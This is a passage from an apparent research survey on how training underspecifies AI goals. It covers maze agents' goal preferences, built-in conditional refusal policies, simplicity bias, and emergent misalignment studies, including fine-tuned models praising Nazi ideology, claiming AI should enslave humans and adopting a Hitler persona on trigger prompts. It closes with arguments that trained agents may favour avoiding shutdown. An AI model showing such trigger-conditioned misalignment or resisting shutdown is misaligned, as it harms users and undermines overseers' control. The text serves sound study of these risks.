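Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and reached a different explanation. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either grid. On a black background, some agents trained to find a yellow line preferred a red line to a green one, about as many preferred green, and many had no strong preference.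 Their training differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes.

An agent's choice between the red and green lines also accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. "Go to yellow objects" was therefore a misleading description of many agents' goal. "Go to objects that are bright in the green grid" would have predicted their behaviour better, although few people would have thought of it.

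Some goals were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, a developer who repeats the training ten times has about a 2 percent chance of seeing such an agent.

### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the goals that agents learned, rather than the seed. Their agents see a small maze from above. They earn 1 point for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, and lose 0.1 points on each step that doesn't reach it. Episodes last at most 200 steps. The object can be black, red or blue, and its shape can be a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes 12 possible goals.

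The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each goal. They then trained copies of each agent further on eight red or black goals, one copy per goal, which produced another 96 agents. The main analysis covers these 108. Another 190 agents had an irrelevant second object in the maze during at least part of their training, which brings the total to 298.

For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. An agent's preference here means only how often it reaches one object before the other. All 108 agents had trained in mazes with a single object, so no reward had depended on a choice between two.

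The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object $a$ over object $b$ with probability $\sigma(V_a - V_b)$, the formula used for reward models. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest, using no information about the agent's training. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the unseen pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent that prefers a ring to a plus sign and a plus sign to a diamond will thus usually prefer the ring to the diamond. The percentage measures how consistent an agent's choices are with one another.

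Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco's agents, which had a different network and saw different pictures, had followed colour, so neither result seems to be a general rule.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never lost reward by going to one.

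When the two goals shared a feature, the order of training affected what the agent learned. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses, than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little need to learn the shape. When the goals shared no feature, reversing the order made no strong difference.

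### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences using only the list of goals in its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten and simulates how training would change those ten.

The method first describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The ten adjustable numbers, the latent variables, form another list $w$. The value of an object is

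$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $S$ is a table of numbers shared by all the agents. It controls how fast each feature gains value in training and how much training on one feature affects another.

The next step turns values into behaviour. If a maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ first with probability

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}},$$

where the 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither. With a single object of value $v$, the probability of reaching it is $p = \sigma(v)$.

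The method then simulates training on a goal by changing $w$ in 100 small steps, each of which increases

$$J = p + \tau h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The first term rewards success. The second, weighted by $\tau$, is largest when $p$ is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming completely certain. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1 + \tau \ln\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 - \tau v$, so training raises the goal's value until it reaches $1/\tau$. A second stage of training starts with the values from the first.

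Finally, the method compares its predictions with the agents' real choices and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the common starting value of the latent variables to improve the fit. These come to 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

A simplified example shows how order effects arise. Suppose that all values start at zero, that $1/\tau$ is 3, that training on one feature doesn't affect any other, and that a cross gains value twice as fast as a diamond or a colour. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond 1.5 each. A red cross already has 1.5 from red, so it needs only another 1.5, of which 1 goes to the cross and 0.5 to red. The last column of the table leaves out runs that reach neither object.

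| Training goals in order | Red | Cross | Diamond | Chance of choosing a blue cross over a blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The two agents with two goals learned the same goals and could both reach them, but they have opposite preferences between the blue objects. In the table, the diamond keeps its value after training on the cross, red gains value from being in both goals, and the cross gains less when it comes second. Similarly, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young modelled their method partly on a 1972 theory of such learning.

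In the fitted model, the cross has the greatest strength, 8.9. The plus sign and the ring have about 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black, the colour of the maze walls, 1.6. Red is stronger than the diamond, which is consistent with the observation that the agent trained on a red diamond mostly followed colour.

Across all agents, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and real choices was 0.151. Giving equal probability to each object and to reaching neither results in 0.368. No model that gives each object a single score per agent could do better than 0.092, so the method achieved nearly four fifths of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. It picked the preferred object in 87.71 percent of cases when the researchers counted episodes in which an agent reached neither object, and in 79.03 percent when they left those out. Both figures exclude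 near-ties and come from agents also used to fit the 57 numbers. For agents whose training histories the researchers had held back, the divergence was almost the same, at 0.153.

A version of the method that considered only an agent's last goal had a divergence of 0.204, so earlier training mattered. A version that used both goals but ignored their order had a divergence of 0.153, almost as good as the full method. Order strongly affected some pairs of goals but explained little of the overall variation.

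The reward did not determine these preferences, since the 108 agents never had to choose between two objects in training. The preferences were still largely predictable from the training history, so the rest of the training pipeline must shape them in a consistent way. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so it is hard to say how consistent this effect is. Some of the remaining prediction error may come from the seed, as it did for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents. The method also needs a list of the relevant features, which is easy to write for coloured shapes in a maze but not for photographs or text.

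### Policies built in beforehand

Earlier training can also give a model a set of policies from which later training selects one. In July 2026, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built such a set into a language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and multiple-choice questions, each preceded by the label A or B.

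Researchers first trained a model on example replies from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The model then replied as each character about half of the time. Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model learned to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to 0 on questions labelled B.

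The questions were the same under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained the prepared model on questions labelled B instead, it learned to reply as Bob and stopped answering questions labelled A.

In a larger experiment, each question had one of six labels, A to F. The model had 20 built-in policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and refusing the other three. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, D and F. One policy answers all three of these kinds, nine answer two, nine answer one, and one answers none. The model came to follow the policy that answers all three almost always. Its accuracy on these questions rose to about 60 percent, and its accuracy on B, C and E fell to 0.

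A simple calculation shows why one policy takes over. Suppose policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$, the model uses it with probability $w_i$, and $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$ is the model's average reward. If we write $w_i$ as $e^{\eta_i}$ divided by the sum of all such terms, and training adjusts only the numbers $\eta_i$, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn above-average reward become more probable, and the others eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with the higher probability gains faster because its $w_i$ is larger. Training can therefore increase one policy's accidental lead over the other even though both earn the same reward.

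The researchers had put all 20 policies, including their refusals, into the model before reinforcement learning, which only chose among them. The specification also allowed a better policy, one that answered all six kinds of question and would have earned as much reward on A, D and F. That policy wasn't one of the 20, and the preparation had made it hard to reach.

The same limitation applies to a further experiment with questions labelled by year. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at 0 because every built-in policy made the model refuse questions from that year. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that training can succeed while generalisation fails in a structured way. They repeated the two-character experiment with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and accuracy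 on the kind of question left out of training again fell to 0. The experiments don't show that ordinary training puts such policies into a model.

### Whether behaviour settles the goal

Any behaviour is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives a point for exactly the actions the agent takes. So if optimising some reward counts as pursuing a goal, even a robot that drops every parcel pursues one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this by considering only goals about results, such as where a parcel ends up.

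Several goals usually remain consistent with an agent's behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to go to the tall wall at the end of each level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and continued to the right every time, which rules out the wall as its goal. Similar tests could rule out other goals, but only those that researchers have thought of.

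The test also showed that parts of the same agent can point to different goals. The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and they did not change significantly when a coin was visible. But the actor moved the agent straight past that spot. Neither component had learned to value the coin itself, and there may be no single answer to which goal the agent had.

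Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals in terms of behaviour. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if it accomplishes the corresponding task well, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. The agent doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want anything. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a particular model of goal-seeking fits the system.

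Checking how well a goal fits an agent's behaviour is still useful. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path was better explained by heading for some square or by following a fixed rule without a goal. When an agent went to where its target had been in training, its path was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation. When a policy had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the goal explanation had a probability of only 7 percent. However, the result depends on which candidate goals the test includes, and this test included only squares of the grid.

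Saying that an agent has a goal is useful if it helps predict behaviour in new situations. The goal "go right" predicts that the CoinRun agent will pass through the wall, which a list of its earlier moves does not. For each of Brown and Young's agents, 24 scores summarise its choices within 276 pairs. But a table of eight situations already covers everything the parcel robot does, so saying that it "wants" red parcels in bin A adds nothing. The same is true of the language model that answers A, D and F, because its goal would only be another name for the list of labels.

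Some behaviour fits no single goal well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached its target. But keys also systematically influenced its behaviour when they had no use. The paper suggests the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Neither a goal of reaching the target nor a goal of collecting keys explains both the agent's success at reaching the target and its attraction to useless keys.

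A goal that fits an agent's training behaviour predicts what it will do elsewhere only if we also know how the agent interprets its surroundings. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent's own model of the world can help predict its behaviour outside the training distribution, because it shows which decisions are best from the agent's point of view. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a coin may not value coins, or it may fail to recognise one that isn't next to a wall. These explanations call for different remedies. An agent that doesn't recognise the coin needs to learn what coins look like in other places, whereas one that ignores coins needs an incentive to go to them.

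## What settles the choice when data and reward do not

The CoinRun agents ignored the coin with every seed, although the reward did not favour this, so some other part of the training pipeline must have caused it. The process is hard to trace in a large network, but we can follow every step in a model with only two parameters.

### Gradient descent with two weights

Suppose the parcel robot computes a score for each parcel by adding a weight $w_r$ if the parcel is red and a weight $w_h$ if it is heavy. The designers want heavy red parcels to score 2 and light parcels that are not red to score 0. The light ones score 0 whatever the weights are, so any pair of weights with $w_r + w_h = 2$ fits the training data, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

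The robot learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If the loss is the squared error $L = (w_r + w_h - 2)^2$, its slope is the same for both weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_r} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_h} = 2(w_r + w_h - 2).$$

Both weights therefore always change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. From (0, 0), they rise together to (1, 1). From (1, 0), the sum is 1 too low, so each weight rises by a half and training ends at (1.5, 0.5). Both results fit every training parcel exactly, but the first gives a light red parcel a score of 1 and the second gives it 1.5.

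If the robot uses bin A for scores above 1.2, the starting weights determine which rule it learns:

| Start $(w_r, w_h)$ | End | Light, red | Heavy, not red | Rule for bin A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | "Heavy and red" |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | "Red" |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | "Heavy" |

In each case, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to the starting point. Which solution is closest depends on how the sensors encode the parcel. If the colour sensor outputs 2 for red instead of 1, the requirement becomes $2w_r + w_h = 2$, and training from (0, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.4). A light red parcel now scores 1.6 instead of 1, so it goes to bin A, even though the parcels and the wanted scores have not changed.

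### Why random weights tend to give simple rules

Engineers usually start a network with random weights, so it helps to know which rules random weights produce. Suppose the robot has a third weight, for the lamp, each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, and the robot uses bin A when the total is at least 1. Of the 5³ = 125 possible settings, 19 sort all four training situations correctly, and in 13 of those the lamp never affects the choice of bin.

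Only four of the robot's 16 fitting policies ignore the lamp, so picking a fitting policy at random would give one of those four a quarter of the time. Picking fitting weights at random gives one of the four about two thirds of the time, because many weight settings produce some policies, while few or none produce others. But "heavy" and "red" have four settings each, so this bias favours neither.

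*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that large networks have the same kind of bias, only much stronger. The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. It could favour simple functions for the same reason that someone who hits keys at random is far more likely to type a short program that prints "AB" fifty times than a long one that spells out 100 letters without a pattern. The argument requires the map to be simple and nonlinear. A network's map is nonlinear, and it is simple because we only have to fill the weights into the architecture and compute the output for each input.

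Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this bias in networks with seven yes/no inputs. Such a network faces 2⁷ = 128 situations, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule each network followed. They measured a rule's complexity $K$ by how far a compression program could shorten its list of 128 answers. The probability $P(f)$ of getting a rule $f$ roughly obeyed the limit

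$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants, so the limit falls exponentially as rules get more complex.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 situations until they made no mistakes on those 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit such a training set, and one picked at random would get about half of the other 64 situations wrong. The trained networks did much better when the correct rule was simple.

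To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by making the random starting weights eight times as large. These networks fitted the training data just as well but made many more mistakes on new situations when the correct rule was simple. When the correct rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. Even the weakened bias made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but complex rules so outnumber simple ones that together they still had most of the probability.

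A bias of this kind makes some policies more likely but does not determine which one a network learns. When the researchers trained networks from 1,000 different starting points, the networks learned many different rules, none of which made mistakes in training.

What counts as simple also depends on how the network receives its inputs, as it did for the robot with sensors for "reavy" and "hed". Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by compressing the list of answers in one fixed order, though they note that other measures gave similar results. In a photograph, a network can detect red by adding up pixel values, but it may have to read a label to tell whether a box is heavy. A bias towards simple functions of the pixels would then favour "red", which is the mistake the designers want to avoid.

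### How much the optimiser adds

Researchers disagree about whether the optimiser contributes much to this bias. Mingard and colleagues compare ordinary training with a random search that draws new weights until a set fits all the training data $S$. The search ends with a fitting rule $f$ with probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the rules that fit. For the robot with whole-number weights, "heavy" has a probability of 4/19. They cite an earlier comparison of several architectures and data sets, which found that training gives approximately the same probabilities as random search. On this view, the optimiser finds the same kinds of solution as random search but much faster.

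In the example with two weights, the agreement can be exact. If both starting weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, their difference is independent of their sum. Gradient descent corrects the sum and leaves the difference unchanged, so it ends at each solution as often as a search that keeps only weights adding up to 2.

A different optimiser can break this agreement. In its first steps, the popular optimiser Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, however steep the slope. If it continued like this with the colour sensor that reports a 2, training from (0, 0) would end at (0.67, 0.67), and a light red parcel would score 1.33 instead of 1.6. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also lists the size of the training steps as an influence on the solution, because it limits how sharply the loss can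 rise around the final weights.

Mingard and colleagues want to explain why networks generalise at all when so many bad rules fit the data, and approximate agreement may be enough for that. They treat the effect of tuning the optimiser as a separate question. But if "heavy" and "red" are about equally simple, a small influence from the optimiser could determine which one the robot learns.

### Whether early accidents persist

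Training is path dependent if its result depends on where it started or what happened along the way, not just on the data and the loss. The example with two weights is completely path dependent, because the starting difference between the weights never changes. Developers often add a small penalty for large weights, which makes this difference shrink. With a penalty of $0.01(w_r^2 + w_h^2)$ and steps of 0.1 times the slope, it shrinks by 0.2 percent per step and halves in about 350 steps.

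When the weights start at (1, 0), the robot fits the training data almost perfectly after ten steps, but the difference between the weights is still 0.98. After 3,000 steps, the difference is less than 0.003. The learned rule therefore reflects the starting weights if the designer stops training as soon as the robot makes no mistakes, but not if training continues much longer.

In larger systems, early differences sometimes persist and sometimes fade. Brown and Young's maze agents kept a preference for an earlier goal when later training did not discourage it. Fehlauer and colleagues trained language models with different seeds, and the larger models slowly became more alike on ordinary text. Early differences seem to last longest where later training data don't penalise them.

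### Pretraining and emergent misalignment

When developers fine-tune a language model, they start with weights from pretraining on a huge amount of text, and a few thousand new examples can change only part of what the model has learned. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the bias that determines how the model generalises from those examples.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply that consisted only of code with a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for the flaw, and the reply didn't mention it. On new programming tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent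 of the time.

The researchers also asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harmfulness. About 20 percent were misaligned, meaning clearly harmful or malicious. Some praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

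The fine-tuning data contain only programming requests, so they underspecify what the model should do. They are consistent with a model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, but also with one that tries to harm people whenever it can.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a harmless purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples were not broadly misaligned. The researchers therefore suggest that the intent a reply implies matters more than its content.

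Suppose a well-meaning assistant writes insecure code by mistake in 1 of 100 replies, while a malicious one writes it in 50. Each unrequested flaw is then 50 times as likely to come up in a reply from the malicious assistant. If the user asks for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so the reply is not evidence of malice. Pretraining could teach a model these associations because it includes text by many kinds of writers. Consistent with this, a pretrained model with no assistant training also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

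The misalignment caused by some other training data is harder to explain by implied malice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, caused some misalignment by training models on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Betley and colleagues caused it by training on number sequences from another model that had been instructed to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that sequences from a misaligned model can have this effect even without numbers with known bad associations.

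### Why training may favour the broad rule

Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is the sum of a general weight $g$, which applies to every prompt, and a coding weight $c$, which applies only to programming prompts. Training on insecure code requires $g + c = 2$. As with the two robot weights, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), so the tendency on ordinary questions rises from 0 to 1 even though the training data contains no ordinary questions. The narrow solution (0, 2) fits the data equally well but is farther from the starting point, at a distance of 2 compared with about 1.4.

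Real models have billions of weights, so this is only an illustration. But according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues have argued that it is easier to make a model broadly misaligned than to confine the misalignment to one task. Tan and colleagues credit Turner's group with suggesting that the broad solution is also more stable.

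How far the effects of training spread depends on what the model has already learned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments in an artificial world with several tasks and subject areas. The effects of misaligned training in one area spread further to other areas on tasks the model had learned well. This may be because the model uses the same internal computations for such a task in every area, which would correspond to a strong general weight $g$.

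Li and colleagues found that they could partly predict where misalignment would appear before any fine-tuning. They ran the fine-tuning prompts and 822 real chatbot prompts that allow a harmful answer through the original model. For each chatbot prompt, they measured how far the model's internal activity was from its average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every closer prompt got a more harmful answer.

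The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise and makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are. They also reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, although the pattern held in many other layers too.

The form of the fine-tuning data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as answers to requests for advice, keeping the content the same. Fine-tuning on the advice form led to more misalignment than fine-tuning on the code form, with an average difference of 52.5 percent. This fits the distance measure, because the test questions resemble requests for advice more than programming tasks.

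They also dispute the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. If it did, they argue, the fine-tuned model should behave like the original model when told to be evil. In all four models, harmfulness after fine-tuning decreased with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the researchers told the original models to be evil, the average was only −0.08. But the individual values ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in one model the correlation was almost the same as after fine-tuning. The comparison is evidence against a single persona that behaves the same everywhere, but not against one that appears mainly in contexts similar to the training data.

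Some of the reported effects depend on superficial properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect came from differences in the length of the replies. When the replies were of similar length, further training could make the model misaligned and aligned again several times, so early training did not permanently determine the model's behaviour in these experiments.

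### Inoculation prompting

If a request for insecure code prevents misalignment, developers may be able to control what a model generalises by changing the instructions in its training data. In inoculation prompting, they edit the training examples to include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on three training sets with the same answers to mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals for new requests. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that instruction was absent, often still in capitals. When they began with an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

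The same method works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, cheating on tests, and unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour, because one that only described a model that writes code had no such effect.

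Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the replies less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. To add this to the model with weights $g$ and $c$, we can give the instruction a weight $p$ that is already 1.5 before fine-tuning. The total is then only 0.5 too low, and gradient descent raises each of the three weights by a third of that. Without the instruction, the tendency on an ordinary question is about 0.17 instead of 1. But the tendency on programming requests would also fall, from 2 to about 0.33, whereas the real models kept writing insecure code without the instruction. Something more specific must happen in the real models, perhaps because an instruction about general malice doesn't fully account for insecure code.

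In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, and the researchers don't know why. Earlier training can change what a later instruction does, but not always by the expected amount.

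Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment in which users ask for insecure code for a harmless purpose. On ordinary questions, GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers added a remark about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1 percent. With the same remark, the rate stayed close to zero for models trained on secure code, so the remark alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with a rate of 0.3 percent.

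Inoculated models could respond to prompts surprisingly different in meaning from the inoculation prompt. One experiment trained models on data that make a model claim to be Hitler in response to a certain format, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models rarely or never made this claim without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), but did so almost every time with the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the claim at a substantial rate, perhaps because it shares most of its words with the original.

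Mixing ordinary data into the training set had a similar result. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1 percent of ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 31.2 percent. The helpful conversations penalise misalignment in ordinary chats, but none of them show what to do with a question in the form of code.

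Later training removed most but not all of this behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 helpful conversations. It still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when the prompt asked for a Python string, compared with 0 percent for the original model.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own models. The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was misaligned under the exact inoculation prompt about 12 percent of the time after training on its own replies, and about 22 percent after training on another model's. The test used supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

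Newer variants are designed to limit which prompts bring the behaviour back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples with the unwanted trait and gives the others varied prompts, including some with the opposite instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token, which users are unlikely to type by accident. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed other traits in the same examples more strongly when the loss covered the instructions and the user's text as well as the assistant's replies.

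### Predictions before and after training

For the robot with two weights, the starting point and the optimiser are enough to predict the result exactly. Simon and colleagues describe a growing number of simplified networks that allow similar predictions. For large networks, they expect theory to predict mainly coarse averages, such as how a model's overall error falls as its size and training data increase. Such an average doesn't show whether a model will answer differently when someone asks for a Python string.

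The distance measure from Li and colleagues comes closer, because it uses only the original model and the new data to estimate which topics fine-tuning will affect most. It fails for smaller changes. Adding one or a few random tokens to a question barely changes its meaning but could change the harmfulness of a fine-tuned model's answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. Distance to the training data hardly predicted these differences.

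A more detailed measure did better, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75 for added tokens and between 0.33 and 0.42 for paraphrases. But the researchers had to fit it to the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers. Developers can therefore use such a measure to look for further problems in a finished model, but not to choose between training pipelines in advance.

Betley and colleagues write that their first results surprised researchers in the field, and the explanations based on intent, personas and stability came afterwards. The explanation based on intent fitted the experiment with harmless requests, but no longer did once Dubiński and colleagues added a cue from the training data. Chance also makes behaviour harder to predict. When Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the same inoculation prompt but different random seeds, some never claimed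 to be Hitler in response to "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others did so up to 90 percent of the time.

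## Arguments from underspecification to harmful behaviour

Some writers argue that because so many policies fit the training data, training will probably produce a harmful one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form, in which we should expect an X if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys and have no strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to trained policies, the argument assumes that many policies fit the training data and reward, that most of them behave badly in situations that training did not cover, and that training is about as likely to produce one of them as another.

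### Testing the premises on the parcel robot

The first premise is true of the parcel robot. If training were equally likely to produce each of its 16 fitting policies, the chance of getting "heavy", the only one the designers want, would be 1 in 16. But we could also treat other sets of candidates as equally likely:

| Treated as equally likely | Candidates | Chance of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|
| All policies that fit | 16 | 6% |
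| Fitting policies that ignore the lamp | 4 | 25% |
| Fitting policies that use a single feature | 2 | 50% |
| Fitting whole-number weights from −2 to 2 | 19, of which 4 give "heavy" | 21% |

The data and reward are the same in every row, so we can't use them to decide which row to use. We would have to study the training pipeline or run it many times.

The second premise depends on what counts as behaving badly. Fifteen of the 16 policies missort some kind of parcel, but only eight missort any given kind, such as a light red parcel with the lamp off. Missorting a parcel is also very different from the harm that these arguments usually predict, such as a system resisting its developers. A policy picked at random from all those that fit would act at random in new situations. If resistance took 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, such a policy would have about a one in a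 million chance of resisting.

Arguments that predict competent harmful behaviour usually count goals instead of policies, because an agent that pursues a goal can act competently in situations it has never met.

### Rewards compatible with training

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that in many environments where an agent can shut down, most reward functions favour actions that keep it running, because a running agent has more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many agents that don't act optimally.

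These theorems count all reward functions, but training favours some over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the reward functions that fit an agent's training. Their environment has a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is best in each state it visited in training. For the CoinRun agents, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

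Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent learns one reward function from this set and then pursues it. They place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more states it has never visited. Their proof swaps two rewards.

Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar depot can either switch itself off and receive 20 points once, or stay at a charging station and receive 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, so switching off is better. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 200 points and switching off worth 1, so staying is better. Neither state occurred in training, so both reward functions fit the training data.

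Swapping the two rewards doesn't always turn a preference for staying on into a preference for shutdown. If the station brings 3 points per step and switching off brings 2, staying on earns 30 points over ten steps, against 2 for switching off. After the swap, staying on still earns more, by 20 points to 3. Every reward function that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on, but some that favour staying on have no partner that favours shutdown.

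In general, let $V$ be the expected number of visits to a state that the agent can keep returning to, with later visits counting for less. In the example, $V$ is 10. If $r_{\text{off}}$ is the reward for shutting down and $r$ is the reward for each visit, shutdown can be best only if

$$r_{\text{off}} \ge V r.$$

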